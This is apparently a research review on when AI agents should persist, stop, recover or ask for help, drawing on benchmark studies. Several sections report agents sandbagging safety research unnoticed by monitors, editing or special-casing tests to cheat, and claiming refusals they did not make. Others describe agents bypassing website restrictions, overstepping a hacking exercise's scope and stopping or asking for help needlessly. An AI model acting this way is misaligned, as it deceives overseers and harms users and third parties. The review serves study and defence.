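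The original model solved 20.2% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on the recovery examples raised this to 25.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 28.0%, and reinforcement learning with recovery practice reached 34.8%. These are success rates on complete tasks, so the method does more than shorten runs. But the training may have taught more than recovery, since the final model also scored 93.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, up from 73.3%, and those problems don't involve a terminal. The agent still recovered from at most 32% of errors of each type, except mistakes in using terminal commands.

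## How should an agent decide whether to persist or stop?

An agent should keep working as long as the improvement it can expect from another step is worth more than the resources the step uses. Current agents don't seem to follow this rule. On long, open-ended tasks they usually stop early, right after submitting some work, and on bug fixes they often continue well after the fix is correct. The best evidence so far suggests that an agent should give more weight to how far its run is from a good score than to how long ago the run last improved.

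### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them. Bold agents, which carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly. Cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity, did better when it changed fast.

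Reconsidering a plan is worthwhile only if it has a fair chance of changing the plan. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and reconsidering takes a fifth as long as a step. If nothing changes, a bold agent that never reconsiders on the way needs the time of 10 steps. A cautious agent that reconsiders after every step needs the time of 12, so it wastes a sixth of its time. But if the hole disappears after the second step, the bold agent walks another eight steps for nothing, while the cautious agent turns round at once.

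A coding agent's files rarely change by themselves, so the agent should reconsider mainly when its own work produces new evidence, such as a test result or a score.

### Most agents stop after handing in work

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when agents stop working on tasks where they can keep improving their score. They analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, which has 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and 1,517 runs on FrontierSWE, which has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Agents could submit work for scoring several times during a run, and only the best score counted. Most of the analysis uses the 724 FrontierSWE runs for which the full sequence of scores is available.

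On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 66% of runs, at a median of 32% of the time budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21%. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the deadline, at a median of 53% of the time budget.

Submitting work seems to prompt an agent to stop, regardless of the work's quality. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but nearly all of its early endings came shortly after a submission. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions. The agent's current score didn't predict whether it would stop either.

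In 87% of the AutoLab stops, the agent claimed in its final message that the task was complete, and 26% of the messages included a claim that it had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. The second kind of claim was somewhat informative, since another run of the same model later overtook 24% of the runs that ended with one, compared with 46% of the other runs in which the agent claimed completion.

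In about 11% of the stops, the agent hadn't really decided to stop. It announced a next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text so the call didn't run, or waited for approval when no user was present. A harness could probably fix many of these by prompting the agent to continue.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much agents lost by stopping early. They looked at runs of the same model on the same task that had about the same score at the time of the stop but kept working. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The runs that continued may have had advantages that the score doesn't measure, so agents might gain less if a harness forced them to continue.

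### Dry spells and headroom

A dry spell is the time since a run last set a new best score. Headroom is the gap between a run's best score so far and a reference score for the task. For their stopping rule, Zheng and colleagues set the reference at a score that only a quarter of other models' runs on the task had exceeded. If that score is 90, a run whose best score is 65 has headroom of 25.

The analysis compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, so neither task difficulty nor the model's general ability could explain the differences. Runs that had gone longer without improving were less likely to improve in the next step. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement lowered the odds of a new best in the next step by 8% on AutoLab and 26% on FrontierSWE, though the AutoLab effect is small and only borderline significant. The time since the last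 improvement had no detectable effect on the size of the next one on either benchmark.

Runs with more room to improve tended to make larger next improvements. On AutoLab, where the average improvement was 14.2 points, a run that was 10 points behind another improved by 6.5 points more. On FrontierSWE, where the average was 9.9 points, it improved by 8.7 points more.

A rule based only on how long a run has gone without improving would have treated two runs of GLM-5.2 on one AutoLab task the same. After 35% of the budget, both had gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points went on to gain another 22.7, while the run with 91 gained 1.0.

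This is partly because a run near the maximum has little left to gain. But the pattern also held for runs between 5 points and the reference score, where a run 10 points higher gained about 1.4 points less over the next tenth of the budget.

### A rule for stopping

Let p be the chance that the next step brings a new best score, m the expected size of that improvement, and c the cost of a step, measured in points. The agent should continue while

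p × m > c

The cost c depends on what else the agent could do with the time. If it could earn more points by spending the same hour on another task, c is high and it should stop sooner.

As an illustration, suppose a step costs 0.5 points, and the chance of an improvement is 15% just after a new best and 8% after a long dry spell:

| Headroom | Expected improvement, m | p × m after a recent improvement | p × m after a dry spell | Decision |
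|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 12 points | 1.80 | 0.96 | Continue |
| Medium | 5 points | 0.75 | 0.40 | Depends on the dry spell |
| Small | 2 points | 0.30 | 0.16 | Stop |

A run should continue when its headroom is large, even if it hasn't improved for hours, and stop when its headroom is small, even if it has just improved. Zheng and colleagues prove this assuming that the chance of an improvement never rises with elapsed time or with the time since the last improvement, and that the expected size of an improvement never rises as headroom shrinks.

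The decision is harder for the run with medium headroom. After a dry spell, p × m is below the cost, but stopping isn't always best, because one lucky improvement would raise the chance of further ones. The proof doesn't settle this case. Zheng and colleagues estimate that taking the dry spell into account would have changed the decision at about 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE.

### Replaying the recorded runs

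The benchmarks recorded the time and score of each submission, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate how other harness rules would have performed. To simulate stopping a run early, they took its best score up to that point. To simulate a restart, they switched to another recorded run of the same model on the same task and kept the better score.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
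| Restart when the agent quits | A single run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after a dry spell | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Stop when headroom makes further work a poor bet | Best other rule with the same working time | +5.9 | +5.4 |
| The same, with the dry spell instead of headroom | Best other rule with the same working time | +2.6 | +1.2 |

Restarting when the agent quits gains points mostly by using time that would otherwise go unused. It used an extra 26% of a task's time budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. For restarting to help, the harness also has to keep the best result from any attempt. When it returned the final state of the last attempt instead, restarting scored 7.7 points lower than a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 points lower on FrontierSWE.

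The dry-spell rule restarted any run that had gone a fifth of the budget without a new best. Its losses in the table are relative to restarting only when the agent quits. Compared with a single run, the combination roughly broke even on AutoLab and lost 8 points on FrontierSWE. A cold restart throws away everything the agent has built, and on AutoLab, continuing beat a fresh run by 6.2 points even after 30% of the budget had passed without improvement. These results are consistent with the classical theory of restarts, which covers the time to a first success, not work that accumulates.

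The headroom rule estimates the expected gain from how much other models' runs gained at a similar headroom and stage, and stops the run when the expected gain per unit of time falls below a set threshold. If the agent quits by itself, the rule starts a new run. The gains in the table are for using half the time budget per task on average.

To set the reference, the harness needs scores from other models on the same task. Organisations that run benchmarks have these, but someone with a new problem usually doesn't. When Zheng and colleagues used the highest possible score as the reference instead, the gain on AutoLab fell to 2.4 points, and there was no clear gain on FrontierSWE.

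Replaying a recorded run shows exactly what would have happened if it had been stopped early, because the agent would have done the same things up to that moment. Replaying restarts also requires assuming that an agent with two hours left works like one with a full budget. This may be roughly true, since agents checked the clock in only 10% of AutoLab runs. The replays also left out the time needed to score submissions and set up new runs, and they could use only the recorded attempts, often three per model and task. The dry-spell rule ran out of attempts more often than the other rules, but it still lost 10 points on FrontierSWE when five attempts were available.

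More importantly, nobody made a stopped agent continue, so replaying recorded runs can't show whether overriding a stop is better than restarting. A stretch without progress is also a weaker sign of trouble than a loop, so these results may not apply to looping runs.

### Carrying on after the fix is correct

Coding agents that fix bugs tend to make the opposite mistake of continuing after they have a correct fix. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's patch (its changes to the code) after every step. After the run, they tested each version with benchmark tests that the agent never sees, to measure how many steps it took after it first had a correct patch.

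On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Qwen3-Coder typically reached a correct patch at step 30 and stopped at step 48. In successful runs, a median of 35% of its steps came after the first correct patch, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for Laguna-XS.2. The agents spent about half to two thirds of those later steps on testing and most of the rest on reading code.

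In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent kept working, broke the patch, and submitted a wrong one.

But the extra steps can be useful, because the agent doesn't know when its patch is correct. For the same reason, no agent can follow the rule of stopping at the first correct patch, though the rule is a useful yardstick. Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch, but the model solved only 43.8% of all tasks. By these figures, an agent that submitted its first edit without checking would have solved about 36%.

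In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested rules an agent could use to decide when to stop. Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after its own tests first passed. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, it submitted the same patch it had when those tests passed in at least 80% of these runs.

One rule stops a run once the same patch has passed the agent's tests twice. In a fresh set of 386 runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a larger loss.

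They break down the loss from stopping early as follows:

loss = r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch later, and δ is the share of those changes that would have fixed a wrong patch minus the share that would have broken a right one. For example, suppose the rule stops 80 of 100 runs, and the agent would have changed its patch in 20 of those 80. If 5 of the changes would have fixed a wrong patch and 3 would have broken a right one, stopping early loses a net two successes.

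The loss from stopping early can vary a lot between harnesses. Qwen3.6-27B changed its patch after a passing test in 40% of the stopped runs with SWE-agent, compared with 10% with the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early lowered its success rate by 2.8 points with SWE-agent and 0.3 with mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the success rate. Telling agents to stop sooner didn't work, but training one on its own runs, cut off at the second pass, reduced the cost by 30% and lowered the success rate by about 1.2 points.

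### Why both kinds of advice can be right

An agent should persist longer in some runs and stop sooner in others. A bug fix is either right or wrong, so once the agent has a correct patch, it can't be improved and more work can only break it. An optimisation task nearly always has some room for improvement, and the harness can keep the best version, so a failed experiment wastes only time.

For a bug fix, we can extend the stopping rule to allow for the agent's doubt. Let q be the chance that the current patch is wrong, a the chance that more work repairs a wrong patch, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. More work raises the chance of success by

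q × a − (1 − q) × b

Suppose more work has a 10% chance of fixing a wrong patch and a 1% chance of breaking a correct one. If the patch has a 40% chance of being wrong, more work raises the chance of success by 3.4 percentage points. If repeated tests have lowered the chance that the patch is wrong to 5%, more work reduces the chance of success by about half a point, so the agent should stop even if continuing costs nothing. But agents are poor at estimating the chance that a patch is wrong. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, reviewers rated finished code as far more likely to work than it was.

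On the same tasks, some models also stop too early while others run too long. On AutoLab, restarting the agent when it quit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 7.3. The headroom rule did little for either model because both already stopped early. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which typically used 95% of its time, gained 14.2 points from the headroom rule.

A benchmark score at a deadline therefore depends partly on how long a model works before stopping. On AutoLab, Gemini and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh of seven models in points gained per hour of the time budget, but first and second in points gained per hour of actual work. The second measure favors models that stop early, since most gains come early in a run, but the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period.

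### Unable, mistaken or unwilling

An agent may stop short of its goal because it can't continue, wrongly believes it has finished, or is unwilling to do the work. These cases may look much the same in the record of a run. In the safety institutes' tests, for instance, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, but that figure alone doesn't show why.

An agent that can't continue should stop and ask for help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested this by adding obstacles to solvable coding tasks, such as making the source folder read-only. They defined in advance what evidence would show that the agent needed outside help. In addition to a refused edit, the agent had to see, for example, that the system administrator owned the folder or that the agent itself couldn't change the permissions.

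Across eight models, agents had enough evidence to recognize that they needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that required it, after 7.5 steps on average. They still made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and in 34.0% of runs they used their whole 80-step budget. They could have ended the run at any time by marking the work as unverified.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%. The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of these runs. On another set of tasks, the share of blocked runs in which this model asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% when the harness reminded it of the evidence it had collected. Once the harness had removed the obstacle after each accepted request, the share of tasks the model solved rose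 from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Making it easier to stop also led some agents to stop too early. In ten runs, agents handed over an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of the ten runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. An agent should try the obvious remedies before it asks for help.

An agent that mistakenly believes it is done needs a different remedy, an external check of its result. Most of the completion claims on AutoLab may come from this mistake, although "complete" is hard to define for a task with no natural end.

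An unwilling agent can do the work but holds back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. This tended to occur alongside signs of ethical doubt about the tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

A developer can tell these cases apart only by changing something. If the agent succeeds once it has the missing permission, it was unable to continue. If it resumes useful work after seeing a low score, it was probably mistaken. If it does the same kind of work well for a different stated purpose, it may have been unwilling.

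### Abandoning or replacing the goal

Research agents often report on work that they planned but didn't carry out. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks. Another agent then compared each report with the code, data and logs behind it.

In 72.1% of the 800 runs, the code didn't match the method in the report, and in 60.5% the report made claims that nothing in the run supported. In 82.5%, the agent found a serious flaw during its own review and then reported its conclusion unchanged. The judging agent agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in its labels for failures of self-review, so the 82.5% is less reliable than the other two figures.

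Simply stopping early was much rarer. Stopping early, sticking with a failed approach, and polishing a minor detail together made up only about 3% of the recorded failures. These agents mostly reached the end of the task, but often by lowering the standard for what counted as finished.

An agent can also replace its goal with one that is easier to measure. In one task, an agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a type of equation. It noticed that the instructions gave the exact solution to one test case, sin(πx), so it submitted that formula without reading the training data and got an error of almost zero.

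In another run, the agent was honest but lost sight of the goal. Its score was the average of six sub-scores, one of which was stuck at −12.1. The agent correctly identified this as the main problem, but after one more failed attempt to fix it, spent its remaining effort on an easier sub-score, raising it from 0.38 to 0.79. That added 0.07 to the average, while halving the deficit on the bad sub-score would have added about 1.

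More time and more feedback give an agent more opportunities to replace its goal. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) is a set of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. While building it, the developers asked an agent to predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder. Over more than 400 attempts, the agent worked out the hidden answers from the errors reported for its submissions. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best physics model any agent submitted scored 0.165. The developers revised or removed the tasks where they found such shortcuts.

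### Refusing an early stop

A harness can prevent an agent from stopping. Normally, a run ends when the model replies without calling a tool or signals that it has finished. A stop hook intercepts that reply and instructs the agent to keep working. *EdgeBench* combines a stop hook with automatic resumption after crashes, so that most runs last the full 12 hours.

An agent can still improve substantially after hours of little progress. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave signal from raw data. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its score rose from 42.8 on the first scored submission to 52.3 after four hours, 59.7 after five and 67.0 by the end. If it had stopped after four hours, it would have missed more than half of that improvement.

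Continuing also did better than starting over. With the same 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one continuous run and 36.1 in the best of six two-hour runs. This agrees with the replays, where cold-restarting a working run usually lowered its score.

Yet running longer brings diminishing returns. Over all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after 2 hours, 48.1 after 6 and 51.3 after 12, so the second six hours added 3.2 points. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on the value of a point, and an agent that always refuses to stop doesn't make that judgment.

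ByteDance Seed compared three ways of keeping an agent going on 14 tasks: the standard setup, one in which the agent wrote itself a lasting goal, and one that repeatedly started a fresh context with the same files and progress notes. GPT-5.5 scored 42.6, 43.1 and 43.4 respectively, and GPT-5.4 scored 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6. All three setups were designed to keep the agent working, so the results don't isolate the effect of the stop hook or show how the agent would have scored if it had been free to stop. Zheng and colleagues report more direct evidence from another benchmark, *Infrathon*, where a stop hook raised scores by 7% to 25% after agents had declared completion, though in only three runs, which the researchers had selected.

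How much harm it does to refuse a stop depends on the task. On an optimisation task where the harness keeps the best result, the agent mostly loses time. On a bug fix, it may go on to break a correct patch. On a blocked task, it can't make progress however long it works, and refusing the stop also prevents it from asking for help, which is the right response. A harness that refuses early stops should therefore allow one when the agent can name an obstacle and show that it has tried the obvious ways round it.

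## When does getting unstuck turn into reckless action?

Getting unstuck turns reckless when an agent has run out of permitted actions that might work but keeps trying to finish the task. The actions that remain tend to be untested, outside the task's scope or impossible to undo. Agents often take such actions in tests that provoke reckless behaviour. This seems to be rare in ordinary use, though a few cases have affected real websites and organisations. The remedy with the best evidence is to give the agent an accepted way to stop and report the problem, but this works much better for some models than for others.

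### When the permitted routes fail

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, eight permitted and two forbidden, and picks at random without repeating itself. The chance that its first action is forbidden is 20%. After six permitted actions have failed, the chance that the next one is forbidden is 50%, and after eight it is 100%. Real agents don't pick at random, but a recovery method that only rules out failed actions still pushes the agent towards the actions it has put off, often for good reason.

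An instruction to "try something different" has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify which differences are acceptable. An agent that can't edit a file could follow the instruction by looking for another way to fix the bug or by changing the file's permissions. The new action can also do damage without breaking any rule. For example, LoopRoute got Jev out of its loops in the cooking game, but more games ended in irreversible mistakes.

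A simple model helps to separate the causes. Let v be the value the agent places on finishing, p the chance that its best permitted action gets it there, and q the chance that a forbidden one does. Let h be the weight it gives to breaking a limit, and s the value it places on stopping and reporting. It takes the forbidden action when

qv − h > pv and qv − h > s

With v = 10, q = 0.6 and h = 4, the forbidden action is worth 2. A permitted action with a 50% chance of success is worth 5, so the agent tries that first. After several failures, the best permitted action may have only a 10% chance of success and be worth 1. The agent then takes the forbidden action if stopping is worth nothing to it, but stops if stopping is worth 3.

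There is no evidence that language models calculate this way, but a developer can influence every term. Telling the agent it must finish raises v or lowers s. A clear prohibition raises h, and locking the file lowers q.

A little evidence also comes from inside a model. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that rose under pressure and made cheating more likely. They labelled it "desperation". The label describes when the pattern appears and doesn't establish that the model feels anything. The finding suggests that pressure can change which actions a model favours, not just how many it tries.

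### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required payment or an access token, bypassed a limit in its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

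*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal but still cut live web access for its internal evaluations in response.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a form containing a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Nothing in that account suggests that the model was stuck, so a safeguard that is triggered only by a loop would have missed this case.

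In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic had already examined more serious incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. It judged that the models had tended to discount evidence that those systems were real. It also judged the models reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. If an agent interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, asking it whether its next action is safe is a weak check.

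The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to break into a simulated network as a security exercise. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because the exercise called for hacking and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

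The rate in ordinary work is evidently far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found fewer than 0.01% of completions got around a restriction. If a completion is one model reply and each had an independent 0.01% chance of doing this, about 3% of 300-step runs would contain a case. That estimate is probably too high for most runs, which never meet a restriction, and too low for runs that meet one repeatedly. It would be more useful to know how often a blocked agent stops and how often it looks for a way around the restriction, but neither the monitoring result nor Anthropic's reports of individual cases provide this.

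### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

Researchers can measure this choice by giving agents tasks with no honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test might expect 5. In a second version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5. The researchers told the agents that the written task took priority and that they should stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes all the tests must have broken its instructions, which the researchers count as cheating.

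ImpossibleBench used 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 short programming problems. On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks with one wrong test and 54% of tasks with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one wrong test, it cheated in only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the tests and returned the expected results.

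Some of these agents may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. One agent justified its code as keeping compatibility with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. That explanation is harder to accept when the tests contradict each other, because no honest reading of the task satisfies both tests. GPT-5 cheated less often when the tests were contradictory, which fits the idea that some cheating comes from misunderstanding, though contradictory tests may also be harder to cheat.

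Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, even though agents get stuck more often on hard tasks. They suggest that even a shortcut requires understanding the code in a large project. In the simple model, q is higher when the task is easier. An agent that lacks the skill to fix a bug may also lack the skill to fake the fix, so more capable agents aren't automatically safer. In these tests, the more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

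Changes to the instructions and the harness made a big difference. The table shows cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
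| Option to stop and call a person, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Even the loosest instructions told the agent not to change the tests. The strictest also told it to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape its code around the tests. These strictest instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but had much less effect in the software projects.

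The option to stop had a larger effect there, probably because the standard setup gave the agent no way to end the run early. The harness required a fixed number of turns and reported each failed submission, so even an agent that had correctly objected to the tests would keep getting failure reports. With the option, the agent could submit a phrase that called for human help, and the run ended at once. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a developer can't assume that it will work for a given model. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave quite differently.

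### Knowing when not to act

Coding tests measure whether an agent cheats, but an agent can also do harm by carrying out its instructions when it should have stopped. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change. The agent should act in the first task, but in the second, a problem such as a failed tool, contradictory records or a missing detail in the request means it should refuse or ask for clarification.

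On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. They got both halves of a pair right only 45.7% of the time. A model that always acted or always refused would score zero on this measure. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored just under 60%.

Gemini reached that score by acting correctly in 90.5% of cases and abstaining correctly in 65.4%, and Opus by acting correctly in 76.5% and abstaining correctly in 79.0%. Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Across all the models, the ability to complete a task was weakly and negatively correlated with recognising the faulty version of it. Progress on ordinary benchmarks may therefore do little to fix this problem.

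The failures weren't all equally bad. When the models should have abstained, their runs ended as follows:

- 59.9% refused or asked, without taking the harmful action.
- 17.8% held back but didn't explain that there was a problem.
- 19.7% went ahead.
- 2.6% went ahead and then claimed that they had refused.

Almost half of the failures therefore did no direct damage, although a user who isn't told about the problem may assume that the work is done. The last group is small but more worrying, because the agent's report hides the damage. In one task, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

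The models were no more careful when a task involved an action that would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In 74% of the failures where the obstacle appeared only during the work, the agent went ahead after a tool had already returned evidence of the obstacle, so a lack of evidence was not the main problem.

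A stuck agent usually has a missing or broken tool, which is one of the easier cases. The models handled both versions of the task correctly in 67% of pairs with a missing tool, compared with 28% of pairs with conflicting evidence. When a critical tool failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 abstained in every pair whose normal version they had completed, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 abstained in only 31% of the pairs whose normal version it had completed.

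Language models wrote these simulated tasks, and each tested model attempted each task once. Three people checked a sample and judged 94% to 98% of the pairs sound, so bad tasks probably don't explain the gap.

### Agents told to persist

Liu and colleagues found the 21-point gap between acting and abstaining without telling their agents to persist. Telling an agent to keep going would probably raise the figure for acting and lower the one for abstaining. The closest evidence is from *ImpossibleBench*, where letting agents submit again after a failure raised the average pass rate on solvable software tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

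Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many tasks are impossible. If 50 tasks in 1,000 are impossible, retries add about 28 passes on the solvable tasks and two or three cheats on the impossible ones. A developer should then allow retries unless a cheat does more than about 11 times as much harm as an extra pass does good. A fake fix could easily do that much harm in a payment system, but not in a throwaway script. Some of the extra passes may also be cheats, which would make the true gain somewhat smaller.

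The same figures suggest that a stuck agent should be told to look for another approach within its existing permissions, and to stop and report if it can't find one, rather than just to "try something different". The harness then has to let the run end with that report, because a stop hook that responds to every report by ordering the agent to continue recreates the setup in which GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks. No study has yet tested such a message on agents that a detector had flagged as stuck.

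### Checks before irreversible actions

A harness can also check an action before it takes effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now uses in its own tests to check for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

Such a check can be limited to tools that can change something. In Liu and colleagues' environments, these are 176 of the 541 tools. The rest, about two thirds, only look things up or verify them and can stay unrestricted. The check can also enforce an order of work, for instance by blocking a flight cancellation until the agent has confirmed that the replacement exists. The harness needs reliable labels for which tools can change something, and some of those changes may be reversible. Safe-exploration methods can estimate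 which ones are, but only from experience.

A language model can act as the checker, but it will miss some cheats. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review successful cheats, the models detected 86% to 89% of those on short problems and 42% to 65% of those in software projects. The models accepted plausible excuses in the code, the same problem that made self-review unreliable for stuck agents.

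Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 irreversible actions are wrong, and a checker catches 60% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. It raises about 56 alarms, of which 6 are correct. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the team spends about 46 minutes for every mistake it prevents. That is worthwhile to prevent a wrong bank transfer but too long for a wrong calendar entry.

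### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's actions can't reach outside systems. It doesn't depend on anyone judging each action, so it protects against mistakes that no checker would recognise. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach off-limits systems. It did find that models had used faulty configurations, though none led to harm outside.

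An agent in a sandbox can't do work that needs the outside world. A team can let a coding agent finish in isolation and then review its patch, but an isolated agent can't book a real flight. Anthropic's decision to cut live web access also makes realistic tests of web agents harder.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the environment, let a stuck agent try an unfamiliar approach inside the sandbox and then undo it. Similarly, Claude lost little by deliberately letting its team faint in Pokémon, because the game revived the team every time. But restoring a checkpoint can't undo actions that reach outside the sandbox, such as sending a message to the police.

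Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent it from cheating when it is stuck. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they couldn't use the tests to guide their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access was especially effective at preventing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, and less effective for models that wrote code to fool the tests.

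Removing a permission can also block a task that the agent could otherwise complete. The nine models in Cheng and colleagues' study often carried on when a necessary tool was missing, so narrower permissions will leave more agents stuck unless the agents also have a way to report the obstacle.

### Asking a person

Agents often don't ask when they should, as *Knowing When to Stop* found on blocked coding tasks. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work, *Noisy-ToolBench*, in which agents given incomplete requests made up the missing details instead of asking.

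There is less evidence on how often agents ask for help needlessly. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents call a person lowered performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, so they can't have done so often on tasks they would otherwise have solved. The clearest examples of needless requests come from *Knowing When to Stop*, where agents handed over empty patches because of a temporary fault.

*AGENTABSTAIN* provides a rough upper limit on how often agents stop needlessly. On average, the models failed 19.4% of the tasks where they should have acted, some through needless refusals or questions and others through ordinary mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks call for a stop. At the average rates, an agent would stop correctly in about 30 of them and could stop needlessly in as many as 184 of the other 950. Even if only a quarter of those 184 failures were needless stops, a person would receive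 more unnecessary requests than useful ones.

A needless question may delay an agent by a minute during working hours, but it can delay the agent by a whole night if asked at midnight. A harness can reduce the delay by letting the agent continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, as long as the harness blocks the irreversible step until someone replies. Too many questions can also make the answers worse, because a person who has approved forty harmless requests in a row may not read the next one closely.
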